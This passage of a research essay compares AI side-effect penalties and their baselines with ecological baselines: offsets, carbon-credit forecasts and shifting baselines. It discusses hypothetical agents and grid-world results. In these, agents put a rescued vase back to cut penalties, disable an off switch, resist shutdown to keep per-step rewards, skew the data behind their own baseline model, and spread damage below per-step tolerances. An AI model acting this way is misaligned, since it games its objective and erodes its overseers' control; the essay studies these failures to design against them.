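The choice between comparing individual customers and comparing total sales matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each of 10,000 customers has a 10% chance of buying something on a given day, and any action by the agent reshuffles who buys. About 1,800 customers will behave differently between the real day and its simulated copy, although the agent has done no harm. Total sales will typically differ by only about 34. Now suppose the agent annoys customers, so that each has only an 8% chance of buying on the real day. The number who behave differently falls to about 1,640, because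 fewer people buy, while total sales fall by about 200. Measured by individual behavior, the harmful agent appears to have less impact than the harmless one, but the harm is visible in total sales.

### When every action changes everything

The same difficulty is more severe in a chaotic environment, where a tiny disturbance grows until it affects everything. A disturbance that doubles every day grows from a millionth of its maximum size to that maximum in 20 days. Lindner and colleagues object that an impact measure then penalizes ordinary actions too heavily, and this objection applies to both inaction baselines.

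Suppose every action except doing nothing leads to the same deviation, D. The agent will then act whenever its task reward exceeds the penalty βD, whether the action is harmless or disastrous. If β is high it never acts, and if β is low it ignores side effects. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because they can predict more of the distant consequences of each action. Lindner and colleagues consider it less serious where only unusual actions have such consequences, since discouraging those actions does not stop ordinary work.

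Stewart-Oaten and colleagues' thought experiment suggests comparing averages over many possible histories with and without the agent, a partial solution like SafeLife's. An agent's movements might change the date of the next hurricane but not how often hurricanes occur over many simulated years, so they would add nothing to the penalty. An agent that warmed the ocean would change that frequency and be penalised.

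Coarse features help for the same reason, but Lindner and colleagues see two limits. Some coarse features, such as the weather in one place, are still chaotic. An advanced AI might also develop its own, more detailed features, and the designer would then lose control over how coarse the features are.

Comparing averages also ignores who is harmed. If the agent's movements divert a hurricane from one town to another, the frequency of hurricanes stays the same, but the people in the second town are worse off than they would have been. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm to a person as a worse outcome than that person would have had under a reference action. They reduce the agent's reward in proportion to the probability of such harm.

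In one example, four patients can each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but is worse than medication in half of the cases. Surgery at only the first point gives 29 and reduces the share of harmful cases from half to a quarter.

The difficulty is that nobody observes the same patient at the same moment with both treatments. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a value for ρ, the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. With normally distributed outcomes, the probability of harm is

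Φ(−m / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂))

Here m is the average benefit of the chosen action over the reference action, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, ρ is their correlation, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the value in brackets. Suppose m is 1 and both standard deviations are 2. The action harms 36% of patients if ρ is 0 and 13% if ρ is 0.9. Both values of ρ are consistent with the same data, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a plausible range of them. BACI has the same limit, since it estimates how much a population changed but not which animals would otherwise have survived.

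### When doing nothing is dangerous

In Lindner and colleagues' highway example, doing nothing leads to a crash, so even a perfect simulator would predict a crash as the baseline. If deviation is measured by state distance, an agent that lets the car crash gets no penalty, while one that drives safely is penalised for every difference between the resulting state and the crash.

Comparing the value of the outcomes instead of the states leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose doing nothing leads to a crash worth −100, keeping to the lane is worth 0, and a reckless manoeuvre that damages another car is worth −20. The reckless manoeuvre then counts as an improvement of 80 over doing nothing, even though it is 20 worse than keeping to the lane.

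The stepwise inaction baseline has the same problem, since the agent can let go of the wheel at any moment. The ordinary inaction baseline is no safer when an agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving. The never-deployed baseline does better in this case because the human would still be driving.

Marklund and colleagues distinguish mathematically between an agent's absence and its inaction. Their model has a set of transition probabilities for each action the agent can take, and another set for a world without the agent. The expected value of that world, which they call the *baseline value*, is their threshold for harm. Since even a broken vase could put an agent below this threshold, they add an *orthogonal value*, the value of a world that develops independently of what people want. They measure how bad a loss is by how far it goes from the baseline value towards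 the orthogonal value. If these are 100 and 10, an agent that achieves 99 has gone about 1% of the way, and one that achieves 28 has gone 80%.

Marklund and colleagues offer both values as tools for theoretical analysis, because calculating them requires knowing what people want. The comparison with human driving is also less practical for a car built without a steering wheel, since no human can take over.

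A known safe policy could replace inaction as the default, but designing one takes time and expert knowledge and is not always possible. Lindner and colleagues regard this as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control. Li and colleagues allow the reference to be a fixed action or one taken from an existing policy. In their surgery example, the reference is medication rather than no treatment.

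### When no untouched control remains

When offices without agents serve as the control, they may still feel the agents' effects through their customers and suppliers. The BACI estimate is then

measured effect = effect on offices with agents − effect on offices without them

Comparing places where companies use agents with places where they don't misses any effect common to both, so the comparison is least reliable when agents' effects are most widespread. If agents raise the error rate by 15 points where companies use them and by 3 points elsewhere, the measured effect is 12 points. If the errors spread until the error rate rises equally in both, the measured effect is zero, however large the harm.

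Even a perfect simulator would not fully separate an agent's effect from background change. Suppose 20 irrigation agents share a reservoir that holds 100 units of water, and each takes up to 10 units while any remain, until the reservoir is empty. If one agent had done nothing, the other 19 would still have emptied it, so measured against the inaction baseline, each agent has no impact on the reservoir. If none of the 20 had been deployed, the reservoir would still hold 100 units. A designer who uses a never-deployed baseline therefore has to specify whether "the AI" means one copy, every copy of the model or every company's agents.

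A company can keep a comparison group for a while by introducing its agent in stages. It could record errors in 100 offices for several months, choose 50 at random to receive the agent first, and compare the changes in the two groups. This is a randomised version of BACI, and randomised designs with controls had very little bias in the real datasets that Christie and colleagues examined. The waiting offices should have little contact with the first 50, and the comparison still misses effects of the agent that reach every office at once, such as a change in market prices. Once every office has the agent, the company's only records of work without it are from the past, so it has to return to a before-after comparison.

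## Offsetting against a baseline that is itself in decline

A perfect control shows what would have happened anyway, which may be bad. This problem arises in conservation law wherever a developer may destroy habitat in one place and compensate for it in another, which is called a *biodiversity offset*. A mining company that clears a woodland might replant a degraded field (a restoration offset) or protect a second woodland that somebody would otherwise have cleared (an averted-loss offset). The usual goal is *no net loss*, meaning that gains at the offset site at least equal losses at the development site. The phrase became popular during George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign. *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future*, by Maron, von Hase and colleagues, reports that at least 37 countries now have laws that require or enable offsets for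 some kinds of damage.

### No net loss compared with what

Maron, Brownlie and colleagues (2018) argue in *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy* that no net loss is a meaningless goal until someone specifies what the loss is measured against. They found three kinds of reference in existing policies. The first is a fixed amount, such as today's area of forest. The second is the amount that would exist with neither the development nor the offset. The third is the amount that would exist if development continued with no offset policy. They consider the third nonsensical for this purpose, because a country that clears 99 hectares instead of 100 could then report a net gain.

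The fixed amount resembles a starting-state baseline, and the world without the project resembles an inaction baseline. Using the last reference would be like judging an agent against a copy of itself trained without an impact penalty.

Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014), in *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*, modelled how the choice of reference interacts with the background trend. A simplified version of their model shows the pattern. A region has 100 units of habitat. Developers clear 20 units, and offsets immediately create 20 new ones, which managers keep in constant condition. The other 80 units follow the background trend:

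| Background trend | Final amount | Compared with today | Compared with no development | Compared with development and no offsets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls by half | 60 | −40 | +10 | +20 |
| Stays level | 100 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| Grows by half | 140 | +40 | −10 | +20 |

The signs match those in Bull and colleagues' results for the first hundred years. In a declining region, the same policy fails or succeeds depending on which column's baseline it is judged against. In a recovering region, a developer judged against today's amount could skip the offsets and still show no net loss, because natural recovery would cover the damage (the remaining 80 units would grow by half, to 120).

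Their second model, of native grassland around Melbourne, no longer assumed that offsets work immediately. Development with offsets took about 30 years to do better than no development. The policy showed a net gain from about year 20 when measured only at the sites that developers had cleared or managers had protected, but the region as a whole was still losing grassland. In the long run, the general model's results were more sensitive to offsets that were never properly carried out than to errors in the background trend.

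Maron and colleagues suspect that most of the public takes "no net loss" to mean no further loss from today's level. Many offset policies are designed to achieve something weaker. If a government promises no further loss but its offset rules achieve only the weaker goal, taxpayers have to pay for the difference.

### Credit for averted losses

An averted-loss offset earns credit for the difference between the habitat that survives under protection and the habitat that would have survived without it. If A units would decline at a rate r per year, protecting them for t years earns

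credit = A × (1 − (1 − r)^t)

Suppose a developer protects 100 units and says they were declining by 3% a year. Over 20 years the credit is 100 × (1 − 0.97²⁰), or about 46 units, so the developer may clear 46 units somewhere else. If the true rate of decline was 0.5% a year, protection saved only about 10 units. To save 46 units, the developer would have had to protect about 480.

After the trade, 100 of the original 146 units remain. If the forecast of 3% was right, only 79 would have remained without the trade, so the trade left the region 21 units better off. If the true rate was 0.5%, 132 would have remained, and the trade left the region 32 units worse off. An inspector who visits the site in year 20 finds the same 100 units in both cases.

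Maron, Bull and colleagues, in *Locking in loss*, examined offset policies across Australia and found that the credit calculations implied losses of up to 4.2% a year. On average, the assumed declines were more than five times steeper than recent losses of woody vegetation. Few of the policies stated the assumption. Even when the forecast is accurate, offsetting "locks in" the decline, because developers may clear as much habitat as the protection saves.

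A safety margin doesn't help much when the forecast is this inaccurate. Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5 setting the baseline* (2025) reports that South Australia's scheme aims for benefits 10% greater than the impacts. In the example above, that would reduce the permitted clearing from 46 units to about 41, which is still more than four times the real gain.

Developers can also claim credit for averting losses that the policy would have required someone to compensate for anyway. In an example from Maron and colleagues' 2018 paper, a mining company plans to destroy 500 threatened plants. It offers to protect 700 others on its own lease and says there was an 80% chance it would have mined that land too, so it claims a benefit of 0.8 × 700 = 560 plants. But a second mine would have needed its own offset, so the real benefit is zero. If the company instead bought the neighbouring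 farm and removed the livestock, it would save 200 plants from grazing and add 50, for a real benefit of 250 plants, half of what it owes.

Gordon, Bull and colleagues (2015) argue in *Perverse incentives risk undermining biodiversity offset policies* that even soundly designed schemes can make decline worse. They can create an incentive to cut back other conservation work. The British Ecological Society's *Biodiversity offsetting* explains that improving a species' outlook leaves fewer losses to avert and so fewer credits to sell. If a government halved the rate of decline in the example from 3% to 1.5%, the credit for protecting 100 units would fall from 46 to 26. Everyone who sells or needs credits would have a reason to oppose the improvement. Gordon and colleagues also warn that offset schemes can draw volunteers away from other projects, and that the public may mistake offsets for environmental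 gains when they only cancel a loss.

There is little field evidence on averted-loss offsets, and it is discouraging. The later review by Maron and colleagues cites robust evaluations in New South Wales and Victoria that found little or no additional gain from them. The review also describes an alternative used in England and Australia's Northern Territory, which require a net gain over a fixed baseline, so developers there must create or improve habitat and get no credit for averting a forecast loss.

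### Forecasts of deforestation

Forest carbon projects provide the most evidence on how accurate such forecasts are. Under REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), a project protects a tropical forest and sells one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it keeps out of the air. The number of credits depends on how much deforestation the developer forecast and how much occurred, with a deduction for clearing that moved elsewhere.

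*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 such projects with matched controls, each a weighted mix of similar properties. Four projects had consistently less deforestation than their controls, but only one of these differences was larger than chance would explain. Every forecast extrapolated from past deforestation was higher than the deforestation that later occurred in the project's control.

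Much of that error may have been unintentional. Brazil cut deforestation sharply in the Amazon between 2004 and 2012, so forecasts based on earlier years were too high, and the projects could claim credit for reductions the government had achieved. Only one of the 12 projects used a simulation model instead of a historical trend, and it forecast less deforestation than occurred in its control.

That explanation is weaker for *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), which examined 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries, none of which had a comparable national decline. Of the 26 project sites with acceptable controls, six showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough data, the developers' forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the controls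 supported only 5.5 million, or 6.2%. West and colleagues suggest the excess may come from poor foresight, baselines that stayed fixed for ten years, or deliberate inflation to sell more credits, but their comparison can't tell which of these caused it.

Verra, which certifies the projects, objected to press coverage that relied on the developers' forecasts. It says it issues credits for the reductions projects deliver, not for predictions. This is a fair point about the 89 million, since the 18 projects had received only 62 million credits by late 2021, but 5.5 million is still only 9% of 62 million. Delivered reductions also still depend on the baseline, because they are measured as the gap between the baseline and what happened.

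Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, made a more detailed case against the published version of the 2023 study, which has slightly different figures. The group includes staff of a forest-mapping company and a member of a Verra advisory group. Their first complaint concerns the satellite data. If satellites detect a fraction R_d of real clearing and wrongly report clearing in a fraction R_f of intact forest, then

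measured difference = true difference × (R_d − R_f)

For dry African woodland, the assumed values are R_d = 0.19 and R_f = 0.08, so a project that stopped all deforestation would appear to have stopped only 11% of it. For wet tropical forest, the values are 0.83 and 0.002, and the same project would appear to have stopped about 83%. The understatement therefore matters a good deal for Tanzania and Zambia but much less for the rainforests of Peru.

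Mitchard and colleagues' criticism of the controls is harder to dismiss. One project in dense Congolese rainforest had four control areas, three of them in savanna. Of 30 sites, 24 failed at least one of two stricter tests of whether the control had tracked the project area before the project began. Removing a single filter from the matching procedure reversed the result for seven sites. They also found calculation errors, but correcting these raises the share of justified credits only from 6.1% to 9.8%.

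Later work has shifted both sides' positions somewhat. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, co-authored by West, combines six independent evaluations of 44 projects. Most of the projects reduced deforestation, but together they claimed 10.7 times the reduction that the evaluations support. The gap came from biased selection of the projects' own control areas and from their modelling, not from the choice of forest data. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, studied 52 projects in 12 countries and found significant reductions in a minority of project units. Only 19% achieved what they had reported, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*.

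Recent initiatives are changing the rules so that parties with no stake in the credits do the assessment and project developers have less choice of method. The 44-project synthesis describes these changes as critical but insufficient, and recommends that certifiers issue credits only after the fact, based on a comparison with a credible control. As West and colleagues recognised in 2020, this would leave investors uncertain, because no one could know how many credits a project had earned until outcomes elsewhere were known. West et al. (2025), in *Demystifying voluntary carbon credits*, complain that market players have been slow or reluctant to fix known faults. Bull (2026), in *Nature finance*, still argues for keeping some offsets, partly because without them developers might go back to not quantifying their damage at all.

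### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent undoes its own good work because the baseline includes a loss. A vase on a moving conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The episode lasts 20 steps, and moving carries no penalty. The designer wants the agent to remove the vase and then leave it alone.

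Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the penalty for this is 0.5 points a step for the last 15 steps, or 7.5 in total. The agent can avoid most of that by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. It has already collected the 50 points and keeps them either way, so it would still do this if the reward had been 5,000.

Scores ran from 0, for putting the vase back, to 1, for leaving it safe. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Penalties with the starting-state baseline worked well, since the vase was intact at the start, and so did those with the stepwise inaction baseline. With the inaction baseline, the results depended on the deviation measure:

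| Deviation measure | Discounted | Undiscounted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreachability | Puts the vase back | Leaves it safe |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Puts the vase back | Leaves it safe |
| Relative reachability, losses and gains | Puts the vase back | Puts the vase back |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Mixed | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, losses and gains | Puts the vase back | Not tested |

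A discounted measure treats a state as partly lost if it takes longer to reach, while an undiscounted one treats it as lost only if the agent can't reach it at all. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the undiscounted measures that count only losses don't penalise it, and the agent has nothing to offset. A measure that also counts gains penalises the agent for rescuing the vase.

The two successful combinations have other faults. Undiscounted unreachability does not distinguish small irreversible changes from large ones. Undiscounted relative reachability, counting only losses, failed a separate test when used with the inaction baseline, because the agent disabled an off switch that would have ended the episode early.

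The comparison with biodiversity offsets is an inference, and the two cases differ in how they treat improvements on the baseline. A developer gets credit for doing better than the baseline and can use it to offset damage elsewhere. The agent gets only a penalty for saving the vase, so it destroys that same vase. If a designer gave credit for improvements, an agent could behave like the developer by rescuing 20 files that a faulty program was about to delete, then deleting 20 others at no net penalty.

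### When an agent should undo its effects

People want some offsetting. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example in which an agent has to go shopping and opens the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so it should close the door, which undoes its own earlier action. They decide whether the agent should reverse an effect by looking at the effect's role in the task. The agent should reverse the open door because it was only a means to the task, but it should leave the vase on the conveyor belt unbroken because that was the task's purpose.

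Conservation rules contain a similar distinction. Developers are supposed to avoid damage, reduce what they can't avoid and repair temporary damage on site before they turn to offsets. Removing an access road after construction is a repair of this kind, comparable to closing the door.

An impact penalty can't make this distinction by itself, because an open door and a saved vase are both deviations from the inaction baseline. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) proposed keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. Instead of rewarding the agent once for removing the vase, the designer rewards it at every step while the vase is safe. If the reward is 1 point a step and the penalty for the deviation is 0.4, the agent gains 0.6 a step by keeping the vase safe and nothing by letting it break. The penalty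 still gives it a reason to close the front door, since no reward depends on the door being open. The argument for this division is that a reward should describe what the agent is meant to achieve, while nobody can list everything it should leave alone.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. The first is that a state in which the task is done can still contain side effects. The designer doesn't know exactly how large the penalty for the task's own consequences will be, so has to set the reward higher than seems necessary. If the reward is 20 points a step and the penalty for those consequences is 5, the agent will accept up to 15 points of further penalties at each step to keep the task done, perhaps by locking everyone out of the room with the vase.

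They also point out that many tasks have no finished state. An agent that answers customers' messages, for example, earns its reward a little at a time and never finishes the job for good.

Finally, rewarding the agent at every step gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. At 0.6 points a step, it would lose 9 points if it were shut down with 15 steps left. With a single reward, it would lose nothing by being switched off after the rescue. The remedy therefore replaces one safety problem with another that could be worse, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved.

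For tasks where the designer can't reward the finished state, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. Once the agent has been rewarded for saving the vase, the new baseline contains a safe vase. This requires rewards to be rare and tied to real completion, because each restart also adds any damage done so far to the baseline. Vika would therefore add a forecast of delayed effects at each restart.

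### Who gains from a pessimistic forecast

A developer who forecasts a steeper decline gets more credit for the same protection. An AI agent might gain in a similar way if it could influence the model that predicts its baseline. This is an inference from how the penalty works. Krakovna and colleagues did not test it, because their experiments took the baseline from a perfect model that the agent couldn't affect.

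Outside a simulator, the designer would have to train the baseline model on data, and the agent might supply some of that data through the logs it writes or the folders it chooses to inspect. Suppose an office has 100 old files, and staff would delete 5 of them this month without the agent. If the model predicts that they would delete 30, the agent can leave only 70 files without penalty, although that is 25 fewer than would have remained without it. Even if the agent has no intention to deceive, training will tend to reinforce any record-keeping habit that makes the model predict greater losses and so reduces the penalties.

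Experience with carbon markets suggests that whoever benefits from a forecast should not control it. A designer could train the baseline model only on records from before the agent arrived, then check its predictions in offices that the agent cannot reach. If the model predicts 30 deletions in those offices and staff make 5, the designer knows the forecast is wrong before using it to excuse anything the agent does. West and colleagues warn in their 2023 study that a project could make itself look better by having its control forest degraded. The agent must therefore have no way to affect the comparison offices.

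## How a baseline creeps when it is reset after every change

With the inaction baseline, an agent keeps being penalized for its earlier changes, so it can gain by putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. The stepwise inaction baseline removes that incentive by comparing each action only with doing nothing for that step. But it also makes everything the agent did earlier part of the baseline. Fisheries scientists have seen the same pattern in their own profession.

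In a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists judges change against the stocks that existed when it started work. The next generation starts with a smaller stock and treats that as normal, a pattern Pauly called *shifting baseline syndrome*. Suppose a stock loses 20% during each of four successive careers. Each generation reports a 20% loss, but by the end of the fourth career the stock has fallen by 59%.

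People noticed shifting baselines before the term existed. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) quotes H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official who in 1903 compared fishers' answers about whether the supply of Murray cod was falling. Dannevig noted how evenly their opinions changed with age.

### Two kinds of forgetting

*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth et al., 2009) distinguishes two forms of the syndrome. In *generational amnesia*, younger people don't know what conditions were like before their time. In *personal amnesia*, people forget what they themselves saw and believe things were always as they are now.

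Proving generational or personal amnesia takes biological data as well as a survey of opinions. Without the data, a researcher can't tell whether younger people are unaware of a real decline or older people have imagined it. The ecosystem must have changed, and the changes that people report must agree with the data. If both conditions hold and perceptions differ with age or experience, generational amnesia may be the cause. If people believe that present conditions also held in the past, they may have personal amnesia.

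The best-known survey is *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), by Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues, who interviewed 108 Mexican fishers in three age groups. The oldest group named about five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers knew that large fish had once been common.

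*Fishers’ knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea* found a smaller difference. Novices named an average of 2.5 depleted commercial species, experienced fishers 3.7 and veterans 5.4. Every veteran could name a bottom-dwelling invertebrate that had declined, while 46% of novices said that none had. Experience accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how many commercial species fishers named.

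Where records are poor, researchers may have to rely on the same interviews to show both that a decline happened and that people have forgotten it. Mongabay's *Shifting baselines in Cabo Verde after 50 years of declining fish stocks* (2024) describes a study in Cabo Verde, where catch records are incomplete. Researchers asked fish workers how catches had changed and found a major decline, but young fishers and fishmongers did not fully realise its scale. To the extent that the decline is known only from older people's memories, it can't be used to check whether those memories are accurate.

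Photographs can provide a separate record. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 1,275 fish in photographs taken at the Key West docks between 1956 and 2007. Crews hung the day's largest fish on display boards. The boards stayed the same height, so they gave the photographs a scale. The average trophy weighed 19.9 kg in the late 1950s and 2.3 kg in 2007. Large groupers made up 66% of the early catch by weight. By 2007, 72% of the trophies were snappers, which averaged about 34 cm long. The decline remained when McClenachan left out species that anglers are no longer allowed to keep.

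The inflation-adjusted price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48 a day, and passenger numbers per trip showed no significant change between 1982 and 2006. McClenachan interprets this as a shifted baseline among the customers. That is plausible, but nobody asked them what they thought the reef used to hold, and some may simply enjoy a day at sea. The photographs are good evidence that the fish changed, but only indirect evidence about customers' perceptions.

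The early photographs don't show an undisturbed reef either. Commercial crews had fished the large groupers since at least the 1880s and had reduced shark numbers in the 1930s and 1940s. McClenachan notes that longer records generally show larger losses. Green turtle nesting populations with at least 40 years of observations were always below 40% of their historical abundance, while shorter records gave widely varying results.

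### Whether an older baseline is a better one

Alleway and colleagues support wider use of Pauly's idea but criticise how researchers have used it. They say there is little empirical evidence that shifted baselines act as a syndrome, or of why the shifts happen systematically and go unnoticed. Some research has found little or no effect on how people perceive environmental change. Researchers also tend to assume that human influence only makes things worse. When a species recovers, people who grew up without it may consider it invasive or overabundant, which is a shifted baseline in the other direction.

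Their most serious objection is to the idea of a "pristine" past. Indigenous people managed many of these places for thousands of years, and colonisers used claims of untouched nature to justify taking the land from them. Moving a baseline back in time can therefore introduce a different error, which is to treat managed land as untouched.

Turner (2025), in *The “Shifting Baseline Syndrome” Concept Can Apply to Ecosystem Process Rates*, asks whether "baseline" still means anything when everything measurable about ecosystems is shifting. He keeps the concept and extends it to processes. A manager who arrived at Yellowstone in the 1980s, long after people had wiped out the wolves, might see overgrazed stream banks without realising that wolves had once limited the elk. A count of the animals present would not reveal that missing process.

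### Why AI researchers reset the baseline

Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop agents from undoing their own work. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant in 2018. It penalises each change once, when the agent receives any reward for it, so reversing the change later does not reduce the penalty. Suppose an agent makes a change that counts as a deviation of 1 and then does nothing for 19 steps. The agent receives a penalty of β at each of the 20 steps under the inaction baseline, but only once under the stepwise baseline.

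*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still chooses the stepwise baseline for this reason, and because an agent that does nothing gets no penalty. The baseline is also convenient for training, because standard reinforcement learning assumes that a reward depends only on the current state and action. As Vika explains, the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, while the inaction baseline also depends on how long the agent has been running.

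The simplest version of a baseline that is reset at every step misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase takes several steps to reach the ground. By then, it would break even if the agent did nothing for that step, so the baseline includes the broken vase too. The agent is penalised for putting the vase in mid-air but not for breaking it.

Researchers therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which work as follows:

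1. Take the state after the agent's action and the state that would have followed if it had paused.
2. Forecast how each would develop if the agent did nothing from then on.
3. Penalise the action according to the difference between the two forecasts.

The vase breaks in the first forecast and stays whole in the second, so the agent is penalized when it lets go. The method requires a model of what happens when the agent does nothing, but not of the effects of every other action.

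The result depends on how far ahead the rollout extends. Turner and colleagues compared the forecasts at a single future step, which misses anything that happens later. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues instead averaged over all future steps, giving the state k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. A permanent difference that first appears m steps ahead then has a total weight of γᵐ, so slow harm still counts, but much less. If γ is 0.99, the weight is 0.82 for a difference that appears 20 steps ahead and 0.13 for one that appears 200 steps ahead.

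### The open door and the red light

Even a perfect rollout fails when a task requires the agent to start something harmful and then prevent the harm. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues made the shopping trip a formal example, in which wind breaks a vase unless the agent closes the front door behind it.

With rollouts, the agent pays for the vase as soon as it opens the door, because the forecast shows the vase breaking. Once the door is open, a broken vase is what would happen by default, so walking away adds no penalty. If the vase counts as 1 and we ignore everything else, the penalties are:

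| What the agent does | Stepwise, counting losses only | Stepwise, counting losses and gains | Final deviation from the inaction baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the door open | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Closes the door | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. If the measure also counts gains, closing the door increases the penalty, because an intact vase now differs from the default. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly, since the vase would have been safe if the agent had stayed at home.

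Vika's red-light example has the same structure, but the stakes are higher. An agent earns a reward for driving along a straight road to point B. Once it accelerates, the car moves at a constant speed unless the agent intervenes. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing. When the agent first accelerates, the rollout penalises it for hitting the pedestrian, whether or not it later brakes. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default, so running the light adds nothing to the penalty, while stopping probably does.

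Armstrong, commenting on the post, thought the example showed that an impact measure must account for what matters to people, since a pedestrian's death is bad and a pigeon's flight is not. Vika replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up, and that the deviation measure should weigh pedestrians against pigeons. That division seems right for this example, because better weights would raise the penalty for accelerating but still give the agent no reason to brake.

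Krakovna and colleagues changed their recommendation in 2020 to measuring from the start of the episode. Lindner and colleagues found both options unsatisfactory and called for a new baseline that would allow the agent to close the door without giving it an incentive to put the vase back on the belt.

### When small changes escape the penalty

Creep involves many small changes instead of one delayed effect. We can infer from the definitions when a stepwise penalty counts these changes in full, though this inference is not a published result.

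Let N(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. Without rollouts, the stepwise penalty at step k, leaving out β, is

p_k = d(s_k; N(s_{k−1}))

Now imagine several versions of the same period of T steps. In version k, the agent acts as it really did for the first k steps and then does nothing until the end. Version 0 is the inaction baseline, and version T is what really happened. Call the final state of version k x_k. For any ordinary distance, the direct route is never longer than a route with stops (the triangle inequality), so

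d(x_T; x_0) ≤ d(x_1; x_0) + d(x_2; x_1) + … + d(x_T; x_{T−1})

Versions k − 1 and k are identical until step k, when they differ by p_k. After that the agent is idle in both. If doing nothing never pulls two states further apart, the two versions are still no more than p_k apart at the end. Therefore

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T ≥ d(x_T; x_0)

The summed penalties are at least as large as the total deviation from the inaction baseline, so an agent can't reduce its total penalty by spreading its damage over many steps.

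For example, a folder holds 10 files, staff add one an hour, and the agent deletes one an hour for three hours. If the agent had stopped after 0, 1, 2 or 3 hours, the folder would hold 13, 12, 11 or 10 files after the three hours. Each hour of deleting lowers the final count by 1 and is penalized by 1, so the penalties add up to 3, which is the whole loss.

The inequality covers only the size of the agent's penalty, so it can't be used to tell whether the agent repairs anything. The agent at the front door receives a penalty of 1 for the vase whether or not the vase survives.

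The guarantee fails when effects grow by themselves, as an invasive weed or a copied error might. If deviations grow by 10% a step, a deviation of 0.01 becomes about 1.2 after 50 steps. An agent that adds 0.01 at each of the 50 steps receives a total penalty of 0.5 but ends up 11.6 away from the inaction baseline.

Rollouts can restore the guarantee if they all run to the same final date. Each rollout then measures the distance between x_k and x_{k−1} directly, and the inequality no longer depends on how the environment behaves. A short rollout isn't enough. For example, a 10-step rollout would measure the first push as 0.026 instead of 1.2. But in a chaotic environment, rollouts long enough to detect slow growth would also penalise ordinary actions heavily.

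The deviation measure can also let creep through. Suppose an agent can cause a total deviation of 1 either in a single step or in 100 equal steps:

| Rule for each step | One step of 1 | 100 steps of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty equals the distance | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty equals the distance squared | 1 | 0.01 |
| No penalty for distances up to 0.02 | 1 | 0 |

The Mahalanobis distance is usually calculated in its squared form, D². If a designer used D² as a stepwise penalty, the agent would receive a smaller total penalty for making the same change in smaller steps. A tolerance for each step is worse, because damage that stays below it at every step is never penalized. Tolerances are useful because they prevent penalties for trivial changes, but a tolerance for each step needs a separate limit on the total change.

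Some ecological measures, such as the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity, also fail because they do not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose an agent wants to replace 100 clover plants with 100 grasses. Doing so in one step gives a dissimilarity of 1, the maximum. If the agent first adds the grasses, the dissimilarity is 100/300. If it then removes the clover, the dissimilarity from the reset baseline is again 100/300, so the two steps add up to only 0.67.

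Percentages can hide creep from a reviewer. An agent that removes 5% of what remains at each step has removed 92% after 50 steps, although no single step looks worse than the first. Adding up the percentages would give 250%, so a summed penalty does not miss the loss. A rule that permits losses of up to 5% a step would approve all of it. (Measures of lost options have a related problem, in that they can charge less each time an agent repeats the same damage.)

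### Redeployment as a new generation

The inaction baseline accounts for all of the agent's effects since it started, but it resets when the agent restarts. A natural inference is that each new episode or redeployment is like a new generation of fishers, because the conditions at its start become the new normal.

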